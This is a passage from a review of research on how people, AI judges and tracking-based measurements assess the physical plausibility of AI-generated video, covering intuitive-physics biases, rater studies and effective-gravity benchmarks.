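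That objection is fair, but it also applies to rules, because a theory that lets people use any rule can explain any error after the fact. Bates and colleagues propose that people have several systems, with deliberate reasoning separate from the knowledge that guides perception and movement. Watching a clip is probably closer to placing the bucket than to drawing the path.

### Conjunction errors and partial simulation

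The most direct test of mental simulation checks whether people's estimates are logically consistent. If someone imagines a hundred outcomes, the number in which a ball collides with something and then lands on the grass cannot exceed the number in which it lands on the grass. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found in *Broken Physics* that people's estimates break this rule.

In one experiment, 60 people watched short clips of a pink sphere falling towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards it. Each clip stopped after 0.7 seconds, before the two could meet. On average, people gave a 37% chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, but a 45% chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere *and* the sphere would end up on the grass. Random error could produce this order in a single pair of answers, but it should not produce it on average. A second experiment with 180 people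 also found a gap, this time of 7 percentage points, and rewording the question made no difference.

The gap was 10 points in a third experiment with two balls flying towards a bucket, and 4 to 5 points for a ball near a backstop and for still pictures of block towers. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* also describes set-ups that did not produce the error. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people also lose track of which object is which and often reverse the order of events, two failures that a full simulation should avoid.

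Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people may simulate only the objects that seem relevant. The question about the grass does not mention the cannonball, so some people leave it out. If $s$ is the probability that they include it, their estimate for the grass is

$$p = s \, p_{\text{with}} + (1 - s) \, p_{\text{without}}$$

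where $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are the chances of landing on the grass with and without the cannonball in the simulation. Suppose the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting the sphere, a hit puts the sphere on the grass 90% of the time, and a miss does so 5% of the time. A full simulation gives 72% for a hit followed by grass, and 73% for grass by any route. If people leave out the cannonball 13% of the time, their estimate for the grass falls to about 64%, and the conjunction now seems more likely.

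Bass and colleagues tested 60 people on 15 versions of the scene, and the best value of $s$ was 0.87. With that single value, the model's predictions of the gap's size correlated at 0.91 with people's answers. The model also explained why the error appeared in some scenes and not others. Over all 15 scenes, people rated the conjunction about 6 points less likely, as logic requires, but in the four scenes most like the original ones they rated it 9 points more likely.

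This is a strong reply for the cannonball scenes, although people also made the error in a few scenes where the model predicted little or none. It is less convincing for the block towers. The longer question about the towers added that a certain block was heavy, but that block was part of the tower in both questions, and it would be strange to judge whether the tower stands without considering it.

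Partial simulation predicts that raters will tend to miss errors in objects the question does not mention. A rater judging whether a robot grasped a cup correctly may not notice that the bottle the robot knocked on the way fell too slowly. Bass and colleagues also suggest that the straight-down belief could come from a simulation that leaves out horizontal speed.

### Stacks that barely stand

People tend to call a barely stable stack unstable. One of Battaglia's towers was delicately balanced but would stand, and people rated it among the most likely to fall. Battaglia's model gives the same answer, because almost any small error in a block's perceived position produces a tower that falls.

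Bahr, Zetzsche and Maldonado (2025), in *Human Causal Perception in a Cube-Stacking Task*, studied the simplest case, one cube on top of another of the same size. The upper cube stays up whenever its centre is above the lower one. In an online study, 33 people judged 300 such stacks from directly above, with no time limit. Most of them called stable placements near the corners unstable. The area they treated as safe looked like a square turned by 45 degrees inside the true stable area, rather than a slightly smaller version of it.

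Noise explains part of this shape. Suppose the perceived offset between the cubes has an error of 20% of a side. If the upper cube's centre is 10% of a side in from the middle of an edge, the imagined stack stands 68% of the time. If it is 10% in from both edges at a corner, the stack stands only 48% of the time, because an error past either edge can bring it down. But noise of this size only rounds off the corners, while a turned square that touches the middle of each side cuts away much more. People who can study a view from above should also make smaller errors than this.

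Bahr and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a stack would survive a disturbance, and that a cube resting on a corner is vulnerable from more directions. This is a sensible way to answer the question the researchers asked, which was whether the top cube would touch the floor if someone built the tower in real life, where hands shake and tables wobble.

An earlier experiment by Samuel and Kerzel, which Bahr and colleagues describe, also counts against a purely perceptual explanation. People who judged tilted irregular shapes again called barely stable ones unstable. They also slightly misjudged the centre of mass, but in the direction that should have made the shapes look *more* stable. The bias toward calling shapes unstable shrank after the experimenters explained the physical law, so at least part of it came from how people judged the shapes rather than from what they saw.

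People rating generated videos may reject a correct clip of a finely balanced stack and accept one in which it topples. An automatic judge would not necessarily share this bias. In a 2024 study by Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco, both adults and children showed it, but statistical models of the same task had a slight bias in the opposite direction.

### What more raters can fix

Adding raters cannot correct a wrong rule or a biased expectation that they all share. Whether it can correct for noise depends on what the raters are asked. In the collision example, 55% of viewers with a poor view accept the late ball, so a majority vote on that clip alone will usually accept it, however many people vote. But if each viewer sees both the correct and the faulty clip and chooses the one with the shorter apparent delay, they will be right 76% of the time, and a majority of 25 independent viewers will be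 right more than 99% of the time. The majority vote works here because noise makes the two clips harder to tell apart but does not make the faulty one look better.

When a block is finely balanced, noise makes the wrong outcome seem more likely. For example, a stable block might fall if it were 5% of its width further to either side. A viewer who judges its position with an error of 20% of its width will see it fall in about 80% of the outcomes they imagine. A viewer who imagines five outcomes and goes with the majority will expect a fall 94% of the time, and a panel of such viewers will be almost unanimous in predicting one. Adding raters would not correct this error, though giving them a better view of the block would help.

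### Which account fits which event

The evidence best supports simulation for short events with ordinary solid objects or liquids, and it best supports rules for containment and for the rotating bodies that people judge badly. This evidence is mostly about people's answers, which do not show how people reached them. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* leaves open the possibility that general rules could take the place of a simulation. Sanborn and colleagues also showed that a viewer who compares each collision with 50 remembered ones would give nearly the same answers as their model. For anyone who collects ratings, the pattern of errors matters more than the mechanism. The predictions below follow from these accounts, but the experiments in this section did not test them on generated video.

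| Event | Best-supported account | Predicted judgment of generated clips | Would more raters help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and bounces | Noisy simulation | Raters miss small errors in poor views and catch them in clear ones | Yes, if they compare correct and faulty clips |
| Finely balanced stacks | Noisy simulation plus a bias towards caution | Raters prefer a wrong collapse to a correct balance | No |
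| Splashing liquids | Coarse simulation | Raters miss errors of fine detail and may prefer weak splashes | Not for weak splashes |
| Closed containers | Rules | Raters catch an object that escapes through a wall but miss wrong motion inside | Little for the motion inside |
| Gyroscopes and balance beams | Rules, often wrong | Raters accept or prefer motion that fits the mistaken rule | No |
| Scenes with several moving objects | Partial simulation | Raters miss errors in objects that the question leaves out | Only if some of them attend to those objects |

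## People rating AI-generated video

A psychologist who alters a clip knows what is wrong with it, but a generated clip comes with no record of its faults. It may have several, or one that nobody has noticed. To establish which generated clips are faulty before testing raters on them, researchers usually have people screen the clips. This works for obvious faults but misses the ones people can't see.

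### Untrained viewers and obvious faults

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,486 real clips. About two-thirds were third-person clips of 17 physical phenomena, such as melting, reflection and the motion of rigid bodies. The rest were first-person clips of people working in kitchens. Five generators from 2025 (Kling 2.5, Wan 2.2, Hailuo 2.3, Veo 3.1 Fast and Sora 2) produced their own versions of each clip from its first frame and a caption.

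To test ordinary viewers, the team sampled 1,500 of the real clips and kept the 1,121 whose generated versions had clear physical faults. Sixteen untrained viewers watched a random mix of real and generated clips, in equal numbers and without sound. They judged whether each clip looked physically realistic, with instructions to approve it unless they saw a clear fault. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of the same scene. The team collected over 12,000 judgments.

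Youden's J was between 0.25 and 0.37 for third-person clips, depending on the generator, and between 0.48 and 0.62 for first-person clips. Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people reliably detect physical faults, which is a generous description of the third-person results. If viewers approve 90% of the real clips, a J of 0.25 means they also approve 65% of the faulty ones, even though someone had already judged those faults to be clear. The instruction to approve doubtful clips probably explains some of this leniency.

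With numbers like these, a majority vote would discard most of the information. Suppose 25 independent viewers watch each clip and the faulty clips are all equally hard to recognise. A majority vote would reject only 6% of the faulty clips. Rejecting every clip that at least six viewers objected to would catch 92% of the faulty clips and wrongly reject about 3% of the real ones. This rule would work less well in practice because real faults vary in how visible they are, but the share of viewers who object is clearly more useful than the majority verdict.

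Zhang and colleagues suggest that first-person clips were easier to judge because generators have less first-person footage to train on and must handle a moving camera. If so, J was higher because the errors were worse, not because viewers were more sensitive. This ambiguity affects every comparison in the study. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the size of the error, so a higher J means that people are better at seeing that kind of error. With generated clips, it could also mean that the errors were larger.

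### Which processes viewers judge well

In third-person clips, viewers were generally best at recognising faults in the motion of rigid bodies and in solids that change shape, and worse with optics and heat. In first-person clips, they did best with cutting, breaking, kneading and mixing, where a fault tends to produce a visibly wrong shape, and worse with heat, friction, and flowing liquids or grains.

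Some of these differences probably come from the viewers, since few people know exactly where a reflection should fall or how quickly butter should melt in a given pan. Others may come from the generators, which can produce convincing flames and sunsets because almost any flicker or slow change of colour looks right.

Viewers also detected more faults when the process was fast, and J rose with speed for all three generators in this analysis. The force of the process had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade speed and force on a three-point scale. On a check of 335 clips, its grades correlated at a little over 0.7 with those of three physics researchers.

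Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the generators, which do badly with sudden and irreversible changes. Better perception of fast events is probably not the reason, since a short event gives people less time to look. Viewers don't need a fine sense of timing to notice the errors in the paper's examples, where a dropped plate stays whole, pieces of cut food merge again, and an object crushed by a hydraulic press partly recovers its shape.

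### What trained experts found

The same team recruited 90 annotators with degrees in science or engineering and gave them six training sessions. Two annotators examined each clip independently, using slow-motion playback, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Annotators marked when each fault occurred, assigned it to a category and explained what was wrong.

Raters found at least one fault in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. Across the five generators, the rate ranged from 74% (Kling) to 93% (Hailuo) for third-person clips, and from 84% (Wan) to 98% (Veo) for first-person clips. The average clip had between one and two faults.

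In both first-person and third-person clips, one of the most common faults was an abrupt change in an object's texture or fine structure between frames, which the team calls a breakdown of temporal coherence. Third-person clips also often showed materials behaving wrongly, such as a liquid acting like a solid. In first-person clips, objects often appeared, vanished, multiplied or turned into something else. Errors of gravity, inertia and momentum had their own category, which was not among the most common.

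Much of what people detect in generated video therefore differs from the errors in the laboratory experiments. For example, viewers who reject a clip of a mug that falls at the right speed but whose handle changes shape have noticed the handle, but they might not have noticed a mug falling too slowly. Whether they would have can't be determined from the published results, which break down untrained viewers' scores by phenomenon and experts' findings by type of fault.

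In first-person clips, experts found faults in 96% of Kling's output and 84% of Wan's. Yet untrained viewers had more trouble recognising Kling's faulty clips than those of any other generator. A developer who relied on untrained viewers to judge progress could easily think a generator was making fewer faults when its faults had only become harder to see.

### AI judges of the same period

Zhang and colleagues gave ten AI models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the same task as the viewers. The highest J was 0.19 for third-person clips and 0.10 for first-person clips. The models approved almost every clip. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the faulty first-person ones. The models did worse on first-person clips, although people found those easier to judge than third-person clips.

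Giving the models more frames did not reliably help. On Kling's third-person clips, Gemini's J fell from 0.14 to 0.08 when it received ten frames per second instead of one. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised J by about 0.02 at most. Their explanations were also often wrong. In one clip, a block of ice sprays water for no reason and grows as it melts. The experts noted both faults, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanation cited a shadow that wasn't there.

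These models date from around the beginning of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But they show that an AI judge can use the same terms as a developer for physical faults and still approve nearly every clip.

A judge trained on human ratings made a different error, which was to reject real footage. In *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested VideoPhy-2 AutoEval, a model trained to score physical common sense. It gave an average score of 3.71 out of 5 to real recordings and 3.53 to generated clips that started from the same scenes. Under a stricter standard, requiring a score of at least 4 and no broken physical rule, it passed 24% of the real recordings and 14% of the generated clips. It passed none of the real recordings of thrown objects, bouncing balls or collisions.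 Real footage is a simple way to check any judge, human or artificial, because a judge that calls it physically implausible is wrong.

### Errors that never enter the test

The *Physion-Eval* viewer test included only clips in which someone had already seen a clear fault. A clip whose only fault is a fall that lasts 20% too long would probably never qualify. The test therefore measures how often untrained viewers notice faults that other people have already noticed.

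This can make raters look much better than they are. Suppose a generator makes two errors equally often: cups that change shape, for which J is 0.4, and falls that are too slow, for which J is zero. Over all the faulty clips, J is 0.2. If the screeners also miss the slow falls, only the misshapen cups remain in the test, and the measured J is 0.4. If people prefer the slow falls, and J for those clips is −0.2, the true average drops to 0.1, but the measured J is still 0.4.

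The experts' figures have the same limit. The experts found a fault in 83.3% of clips, but the true share could be higher because they may have missed faults in the rest.

The problem becomes circular when AI judges are also scored against human labels. In *VideoPhy*, Bansal, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on human ratings and tested how well it separated clips people had approved from those they had rejected. It scored 73, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But a judge would have to reproduce all the raters' mistakes to get a perfect score, so it would lose points for correctly rejecting a clip in which an object falls too slowly if the raters had approved it.

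Zhang and colleagues also set negative values of J to zero. This does not affect their main results for people, which are all well above zero, but it could affect the results for individual phenomena or for the AI judges. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a J of zero on Veo's third-person clips when it answered without extended reasoning. That could mean it approved real and faulty clips equally often or that it approved the faulty ones more often, and a developer should respond very differently to those two cases.

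Setting negative values to zero also raises averages. If the true J is zero and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, they will average about 0.04 after the negative ones are set to zero. Viewers' ratings would then appear to contain a weak signal across a set of phenomena they know nothing about.

### Recognising newer generators

As generators improve, obvious faults should become rarer, and more of the remaining faults will be ones people miss. Studies that asked people whether a clip was real or generated give some indirect evidence of how far this has gone. The evidence is indirect because a viewer may recognise a generated clip by its lighting even if the physics is correct, or believe that a clip with wrong physics is real. Still, a fault that viewers notice is a strong clue that a clip is generated, so low recognition suggests that some generated clips have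 no noticeable faults.

In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of nearly 18,000 clips. They recognised 69% of the clips from open-source generators as generated, but only 53% of those from commercial ones, and they called 23% of real clips generated. Viewers did worse in *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), where 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists labelled 22 clips. They recognised 44.5% of the generated clips and 66.9% of the real ones. Subtracting the share of generated clips they took for real from the share of real clips they recognised gives a J of 0.11.

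Scenes that display physical processes may be somewhat easier. Viewers in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) were right about 71% of clips of physical events and 62% of professionally made clips. The researchers also tracked viewers' gaze, which hardly differed between real and generated clips but did differ between clips viewers *believed* were real and clips they believed were generated. At least in this experiment, gaze gave little indication of faults that viewers' answers had missed.

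### Violations built into the clips

An older study avoids the circularity because a computer, rather than a human screener, determined which clips were impossible. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, used a game engine to make matched sets of possible and impossible clips. In one set, a screen rises in front of an object, then drops to reveal two objects. The possible and impossible clips in a set contain the same frames in different combinations, so no single frame shows whether a clip is possible.

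The team recruited 540 online workers and told them that some clips showed impossible events, without saying what kind. Each worker rated 40 clips from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%.

| Violation | Error rate in plain view | Error rate behind a screen |
|---|---|---|
| An object appears or disappears | 18% | 30% |
| An object changes shape | 22% | 30% |
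| An object jumps to another point on its path | 28% | 47% |

Hiding the violation made it harder to detect in every case, most of all when the violation was a break in an object's path. When a moving object's path broke behind a screen, workers had an error rate of 51% or 52%, about the same as guessing. This fits the idea that people imagine hidden motion only roughly.

The number of objects mattered much less. Going from one object to three raised the error rate from 14% to 20% for visible appearances and disappearances, and from 27% to 28% for visible jumps. Most people can track three objects at once, so the result does not show how well raters would judge video of a busy street or kitchen.

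Some of the errors were surely due to haste. The workers earned a dollar for about seven minutes' work, and they were wrong 13% of the time even when a single stationary object appeared or vanished in full view. But haste cannot explain why jumps were harder to judge than disappearances, because the same kind of worker rated both under the same conditions. Real objects never do any of these things, so a subtler violation, such as an object emerging from behind a screen a little late, should be even harder to spot.

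### Comparing generated clips with real recordings

Filming the real event is another way to learn what should have happened. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical scenarios, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and had eight generators continue each one from its opening. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real continuations. A score of 100 represents how closely two real recordings of the same scenario match. The best generator, VideoPoet, scored 29.5.

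To check the scores against human judgment, the team showed five doctoral students in computer science pairs of clips from 25 scenarios and asked them to choose the more physically plausible clip in each pair. The team slightly blurred all the clips to make differences in sharpness less obvious. When one clip in the pair was real, the students chose it 197 times out of 200.

This is close to perfect, and far better than the performance of the untrained viewers in *Physion-Eval*. The generators were older, the students knew the field, and they saw the real clip beside the generated one, which is much easier than deciding whether a single clip is acceptable. The students could have spotted the generated clip by any flaw, so their success does not mean that they noticed errors in its mechanics.

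Comparisons between two generated clips were less clear.

| Higher-scoring generator | Lower-scoring generator | Choices for the higher-scoring one |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | Sora | 19 of 25 |
| Lumiere, given several frames | Pika 1.0 | 16 of 25 |
| Runway Gen 3 | Stable Video Diffusion | 22 of 25 |
| VideoPoet, given one frame | Lumiere, given one frame | 10 of 25 |

The students agreed with the physics score in 67 of 100 choices. Only the first and third results clearly differ from chance, and the last pair had almost equal scores. With five raters, the study is a useful sanity check on the benchmark but cannot show which errors people noticed.

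### Whether good looks raise physics ratings

The students preferred VideoPoet to Sora on physics, even though Motamed and colleagues describe Sora's clips as often visually superior and ran VideoPoet at low resolution. The students rated blurred clips, which may have kept Sora's visual quality from swaying them, but they did not also rate the sharp versions, so the effect of the blur is unknown. VideoPoet also had the advantage of receiving several frames, which showed how things were already moving, whereas Sora received only one. Sora also tended to insert cuts between shots, which would make any clip look less continuous.

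Motamed and colleagues conclude that visual realism and physical understanding are unrelated. They measured realism by how often an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, failed to identify the generated clip in a pair. Across the eight generators, the correlation between realism and the physics score was −0.46, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.249). With so few generators, the plausible range for the true correlation runs from about −0.9 to 0.4. The result also depends heavily on Sora, which had the most realistic clips and the lowest physics score. Without Sora, the correlation is about +0.2. The data show that a generator can look convincing and score badly on physics, but not that the two qualities are unrelated in general. The comparison also doesn't test whether looks influence human raters.

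Bansal and colleagues had people rate clips from 12 earlier generators. Approval of a clip's physics correlated at 0.3 with an automatic score for visual appeal. Raters may have given attractive clips too much credit, or better generators may produce clips that are both more attractive and more physically correct. The instructions could also have contributed, because raters were told to mark static clips with grainy or speckled images as poor physics, which lowers the physics score for a visual defect.

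Bansal and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, −0.8, between approval and the amount of motion. When less happens in a clip, less can go wrong, so raters have less to object to. Similarly, viewers in *Physion-Eval* found more faults in fast processes. This is a more serious problem than visual appeal for a developer using approval as a training target, because a generator could score higher by making things move less.

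Raters can judge physics and visual quality differently when asked about each separately. *Proprio* (2026) presents a method for making generated clips more physically plausible. Volunteers compared clips made with and without it. When both clips started from the same image, and so looked much alike, the volunteers preferred the new method's physics in 68% of comparisons but mostly had no preference on visual quality. In the user study for *PhysCtrl* (2025), 35 people voted separately on physics and on quality. The generator Wan came second on quality, although some of its good-looking clips did poorly on physics.

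These results show that physics ratings don't measure visual appeal alone, but people may still rate a clip's physics somewhat higher when it looks attractive. None of these studies tested this directly by rendering the same motion with both plain and attractive graphics and comparing the physics ratings.

Developers differ on whether to separate physical plausibility from appearance in ratings. *PhysLoop* (2026) instructs raters not to give a video a higher physical plausibility score because it looks attractive, though raters may not be able to do this. *WBench* (2026) uses an AI judge trained on about 6,000 clips with a single question that covers both overall appearance and physically sensible motion. A low score from such a judge could mean bad physics or bad rendering, and a generator trained to raise the score could improve either one.

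### How the results compare with the laboratory

The agreement is best for gross violations. In both settings, people usually object when a visible object appears from nowhere or changes shape, but they are much more lenient when something hides the event. Viewers also do worse with liquids in first-person clips, which fits the evidence that people simulate liquids only coarsely.

Viewers in *Physion-Eval* could reject a tumbling box because its edges flickered or it sank into the table, without noticing that it was spinning at the wrong rate. The good results for rigid bodies therefore do not necessarily contradict the laboratory finding that people judge rotation badly. A fair comparison would need generated clips in which the rotation is the only fault.

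None of these studies reported that viewers preferred a particular error to correct motion, as some viewers did with slow falls and with balls that sped up after release. This is only weak evidence against such preferences, because Zhang and colleagues screened out faults that people don't see and removed negative values, and Motamed and colleagues compared whole clips that differed in many ways at once.

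The laboratory results on energy are harder to reconcile with ratings of generated video. In the bouncing-ball experiment, people approved very few of the bounces that gained speed. Tragoudaras and colleagues, however, had three judges rate 42 generated clips, and the ratings correlated with how well the tracked motion fitted the expected type of path (0.77) but not with how well it conserved quantities such as energy and momentum (−0.16). The extra energy is obvious when a ball bounces higher each time, but in most generated clips a viewer would have to work out the energy from speeds and heights that change from frame to frame.

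## Measuring the physics of generated video with instruments

A computer can calculate the energy of a generated motion, which viewers can't easily judge by eye. Tracking software records where an object is in each frame, and an equation turns those positions into a quantity with a known correct value, such as the acceleration of a falling ball. The result doesn't depend on whether the motion looks right, but it depends on accurate tracking and on assumptions about the scene.

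### The effective gravity of a falling ball

If an object falls from rest through a height $h$ in a time $t$, its *effective gravity* is

$$g_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2h}{t^2}.$$

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, measured this for six video generators. They rendered 75 scenes with a sports ball in mid-air, 0.5 to 4 metres above the ground. Each generator received the rendered image as its first frame, with a prompt describing the drop, and made four clips per scene. Software then tracked the ball until it was close to the ground and had almost stopped.

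The generators' mean effective gravity ranged from 1.51 to 2.27 metres per second squared, close to the Moon's 1.6 and far below the Earth's 9.81. A few very fast falls raised these means, so the ball fell even more slowly in the typical clip. Wan 14B averaged 2.18, but half of its clips were below 1.19 and one reached 60. Adding the ball's size, its height and the strength of gravity to the prompt raised Wan 5B's mean slightly and lowered the means of Veo 3 and Cosmos 2B.

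A slow fall might only mean that the clip should play faster. To test this, the team estimated each generator's average slowdown from 30 scenes and sped up its clips of the other 45 scenes by that factor. For Wan 5B the factor was 2.43, which brought the mean to 10.2. Individual clips still ranged from 1.8 to 49, so no single playback speed would correct them all.

### Two balls in the same clip

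Effective gravity requires a height in metres and a time in seconds, and a generated clip guarantees neither. Thozhiyoor and colleagues avoided both by dropping two identical balls together from different heights. Since each ball obeys $h = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2} = \frac{h_1}{h_2}.$$

A ball dropped from four times the height must take twice as long to land, whether on the Moon or on Earth, because gravity cancels out of the ratio of the two times. The heights can be measured in pixels if both balls are equally far from the camera. A wrong frame rate changes both times by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

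The generators did not follow this relation in the 50 scenes tested. The team also compared the times the two balls took to fall the same distance, which should be equal. On average, the higher ball took 6.7 frames longer in Veo 3's clips, more than a quarter of a second, and 4.2 frames less in Wan 5B's. Faster playback cannot make the times equal, because it speeds up both balls equally.

*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to eight phenomena, including friction, pendulums and rolling. In one test, two blocks of different mass slide down equally steep and equally rough slopes and should reach the bottom together. A generated clip of one block sliding looked plausible, and the error appeared only when there was a second block for comparison. In another test, a solid and a hollow cylinder of equal mass and radius roll down matching ramps. An ideal thin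 tube should take about 15% longer than the solid cylinder, so the method can check the kind of extended-body motion that people judge badly.

For most of these tests, the score compares two quantities that should be equal:

$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}.$$

A score of 1 means the two quantities in a pair match. None of the six generators scored above 0.42 overall, which is what a pair scores when one quantity is almost four times the other. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality.

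### A correction learned from 100 clips

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tried to correct the falls. They trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to an existing model, on 100 rendered clips of single balls falling correctly. Training took about six hours on two processors and raised Wan 5B's mean effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43. The adapter also improved two-ball drops, which were not in its training clips.

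| Generator | Mean effective gravity (m/s²) | Median (m/s²) | Extra frames the higher ball takes over the same distance (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | −2.8 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | 4.0 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | Not reported |
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | −4.2 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | 2.2 |
| Wan 5B with adapter | 6.43 | 6.38 | −1.0 |
| Wan 14B with adapter | 5.51 | 5.63 | 0.1 |

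The corrected falls still varied widely. The middle half of the Wan 5B clips had an effective gravity between 3.95 and 8.65, and the fastest reached 16.6.

### Whether a rater would notice

On Earth, a ball takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. At the original Wan 5B's mean gravity it takes 1.05 seconds, or 2.3 times as long as on Earth, and at the corrected mean it takes 0.56 seconds, or 1.2 times as long.

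Raters would probably notice the first error, because it exceeds the factor of two that Kobayashi and Motoyoshi's viewers accepted for most films, and those viewers were stricter about falling objects. About three-quarters of the original Wan 5B clips were slow by more than a factor of two. Raters are more likely to miss the corrected model's average error, which is smaller than the halved gravity that people in La Scaleia's virtual room sometimes called natural.

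This is an inference from other displays, because Thozhiyoor and colleagues did not show their clips to raters. It could be wrong in either direction. A rater may notice that a ball is falling slowly and still approve the clip as slow motion. A rater may also notice the slow fall when the clip is next to a faster one, even if they would miss it in the clip alone.

The nearest direct evidence comes from *The Pulse of Motion* (2026). Gao, Wu and colleagues trained a model on footage with reliable timing to estimate the frame rate at which a clip's motion would run at natural speed. Its average error on real test clips was 9%. They then applied it to clips from 16 generators, and for every generator the estimate was higher than the playback frame rate. Veo 3.1 Fast's clips, for example, played at 24 frames per second but needed about 36, so their motion was too slow by a factor of 1.5.

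More than 15 people then made 1,490 comparisons between original clips and re-timed versions. The originals received a preference score of 19.0%, against 44.2% for clips sped up or slowed down by a constant factor. If these are shares of total strength in the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the re-timed clip over the original about 70% of the time. Raters can therefore penalise slow motion when they have a faster version to compare it with. But the clips showed people, animals, vehicles and nature, and the study did not report how the preference varied with the size of the slowdown.

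### Late releases and clip length

Some of the low gravity values may come from balls that started falling late. Thozhiyoor and colleagues describe how they detected the impact but not how they detected the release. If they timed the fall from the start of the clip, any delay before the release would count as part of the fall.

Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, found that such waits can be long. They filmed real objects being dropped and had six generators continue the scene from the moment of release. The object typically started to fall after 0.94 seconds in Veo 3.1's videos and after 1.73 seconds in Runway Gen-4.5's. If a 0.94-second wait were counted as part of the fall, a ball that then fell one metre under normal gravity would appear to have an effective gravity of only 1.0 m/s².

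Late releases don't fully explain the low accelerations. When Arriaga Santana and colleagues fitted an acceleration to the falling motion alone, the means were still low for Runway (5.35), Veo (4.47) and a model called PhyWorld (3.36). Cosmos 3 averaged 8.09, but with a standard deviation of 11.94, so it's possible that few of its clips were close to correct. Veo's median fall lasted 0.21 seconds, almost the same as the real 0.20, which shows that a fall can have the right duration and the wrong acceleration. For example, an object that drops 20 cm at a constant speed of 1 metre per second also takes 0.20 seconds.

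Clip length also affects the measurements. In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had generators produce the same scene at different lengths and found that events stretched to fill the clip. Apparent gravity was 5.6 to 7.3 times higher in three-second clips than in eight-second ones. A developer who compares two generators at different clip lengths could mistake this effect for a difference in physics.

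Li and colleagues also generated videos of balls rolling along tracks with humps, without saying in the prompt what should happen. In 43 of 49 clips, the ball crossed a hump higher than its starting point, which is impossible without extra energy. When the prompt said that a ball would end up in a tray, it did so in every clip from Cosmos 3 Nano, compared with 7% of clips when the prompt was neutral. A test whose prompt states the correct outcome may therefore measure how well a generator follows instructions.

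### Estimating physical constants

Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, measured friction and viscosity as well as gravity. They filmed real objects in front of a checkerboard of known size and kept the motion at a fixed distance from the camera, so that pixels converted reliably to metres. The generators then continued these scenes. Fitting a curve to the tracked positions gives the acceleration $a$, and for a block on a slope of angle $\theta$ the friction coefficient follows from

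$$\mu = \frac{g\sin\theta - a}{g\cos\theta}.$$

For viscosity, they used the steady speed of a steel ball sinking through glycerine, corn syrup or honey. The ball sinks more slowly in thicker liquids.

On the real footage, the method measured gravity accurately, at 9.78 m/s² for straight drops and 9.85 for thrown objects. Generated clips usually had realistic paths but wrong constants. In simulated straight drops, gravity averaged 10.5 for Cosmos 2.5, 5.8 for Kling 3.0, 1.2 for Wan 2.2 and slightly below zero for CogVideoX, whose objects accelerated upwards on average. The Cosmos models had an advantage because they received several frames of motion, while the others received one picture.

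Most generators gave rubber more friction than plastic, but they barely distinguished the liquids. This combination is difficult for raters, who tend to judge the path of a motion better than its speed.

### Faults in robot video

Robot video needs different measurements, because many of its faults occur where a gripper meets an object. In *RoboProbe*, Yang and colleagues built five measures of whether objects move only after contact, whether objects vanish or multiply, whether solids pass through each other, whether the robot's rigid parts bend, and whether the handled object changes shape.

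Of the five measures, the check on the robot's parts is the closest to a pure measurement. Software tracks points on each link of the arm in three dimensions and finds the single rotation and shift that best fits their movement. If the link is rigid, the fit should account for almost all of the movement, so the score is the remaining displacement divided by the link's length. The other four measures partly rely on an AI model's judgment. To detect solids that pass through each other, for example, software uses geometry to select suspicious frames, and Gemini examines them.

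The team compared the scores with human labels for 761 generated clips, plus 130 real ones that they assumed were free of faults. They used the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty clip gets a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. The five measures averaged 0.894, against 0.828 for Gemini 4 Argon when it judged 16 evenly spaced frames. For solidity, choosing the frames by geometry raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.894 with the same AI model.

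The measures also flagged 8% to 18% of the real clips, depending on the fault. Their thresholds came from the same human labels used to test them, so the flagging rates may not carry over to other clips. For Cosmos 3 Nano, the solidity measure flagged 30% of clips, while the annotators found a violation in 10.5%. False alarms probably explain much of this gap, but annotators could also have missed objects that overlapped for only a few frames.

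None of the five measures covers fall time, momentum or energy. A clip of a robot dropping a bottle could therefore pass all five even if the bottle fell as slowly as it would on the Moon.

### What a generator finds likely

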